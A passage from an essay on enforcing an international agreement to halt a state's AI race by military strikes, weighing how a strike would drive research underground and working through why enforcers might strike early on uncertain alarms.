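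A leader who ordered a strike would have to negotiate with the government he had just bombed. The researcher who modeled the delay doubts that the time would be worth much, because the attack would confirm the fears that had driven the race. The attacked state would probably scatter its research, move it into protected sites and put the armed forces in charge. If it accepted inspections under threat, it would have strong reasons to evade them. Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites since 2025. The enforcers might therefore know less when deciding on a second strike than they did before the first.

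Enforcers also have a reason to strike before they are sure, because a late strike causes less delay. Suppose that striking after one alarm, when the chance of a real breach is 27 percent, would delay a real project by four years. Waiting for a second alarm would raise the chance to 87 percent but cut the delay to one year. Counting false alarms as zero delay, an early strike would gain about 1.1 years on average and a late one about 0.9. If both carried the same risk of war, a president who cared only about delay would strike early, and nearly three times out of four would bomb a country that had kept the agreement.
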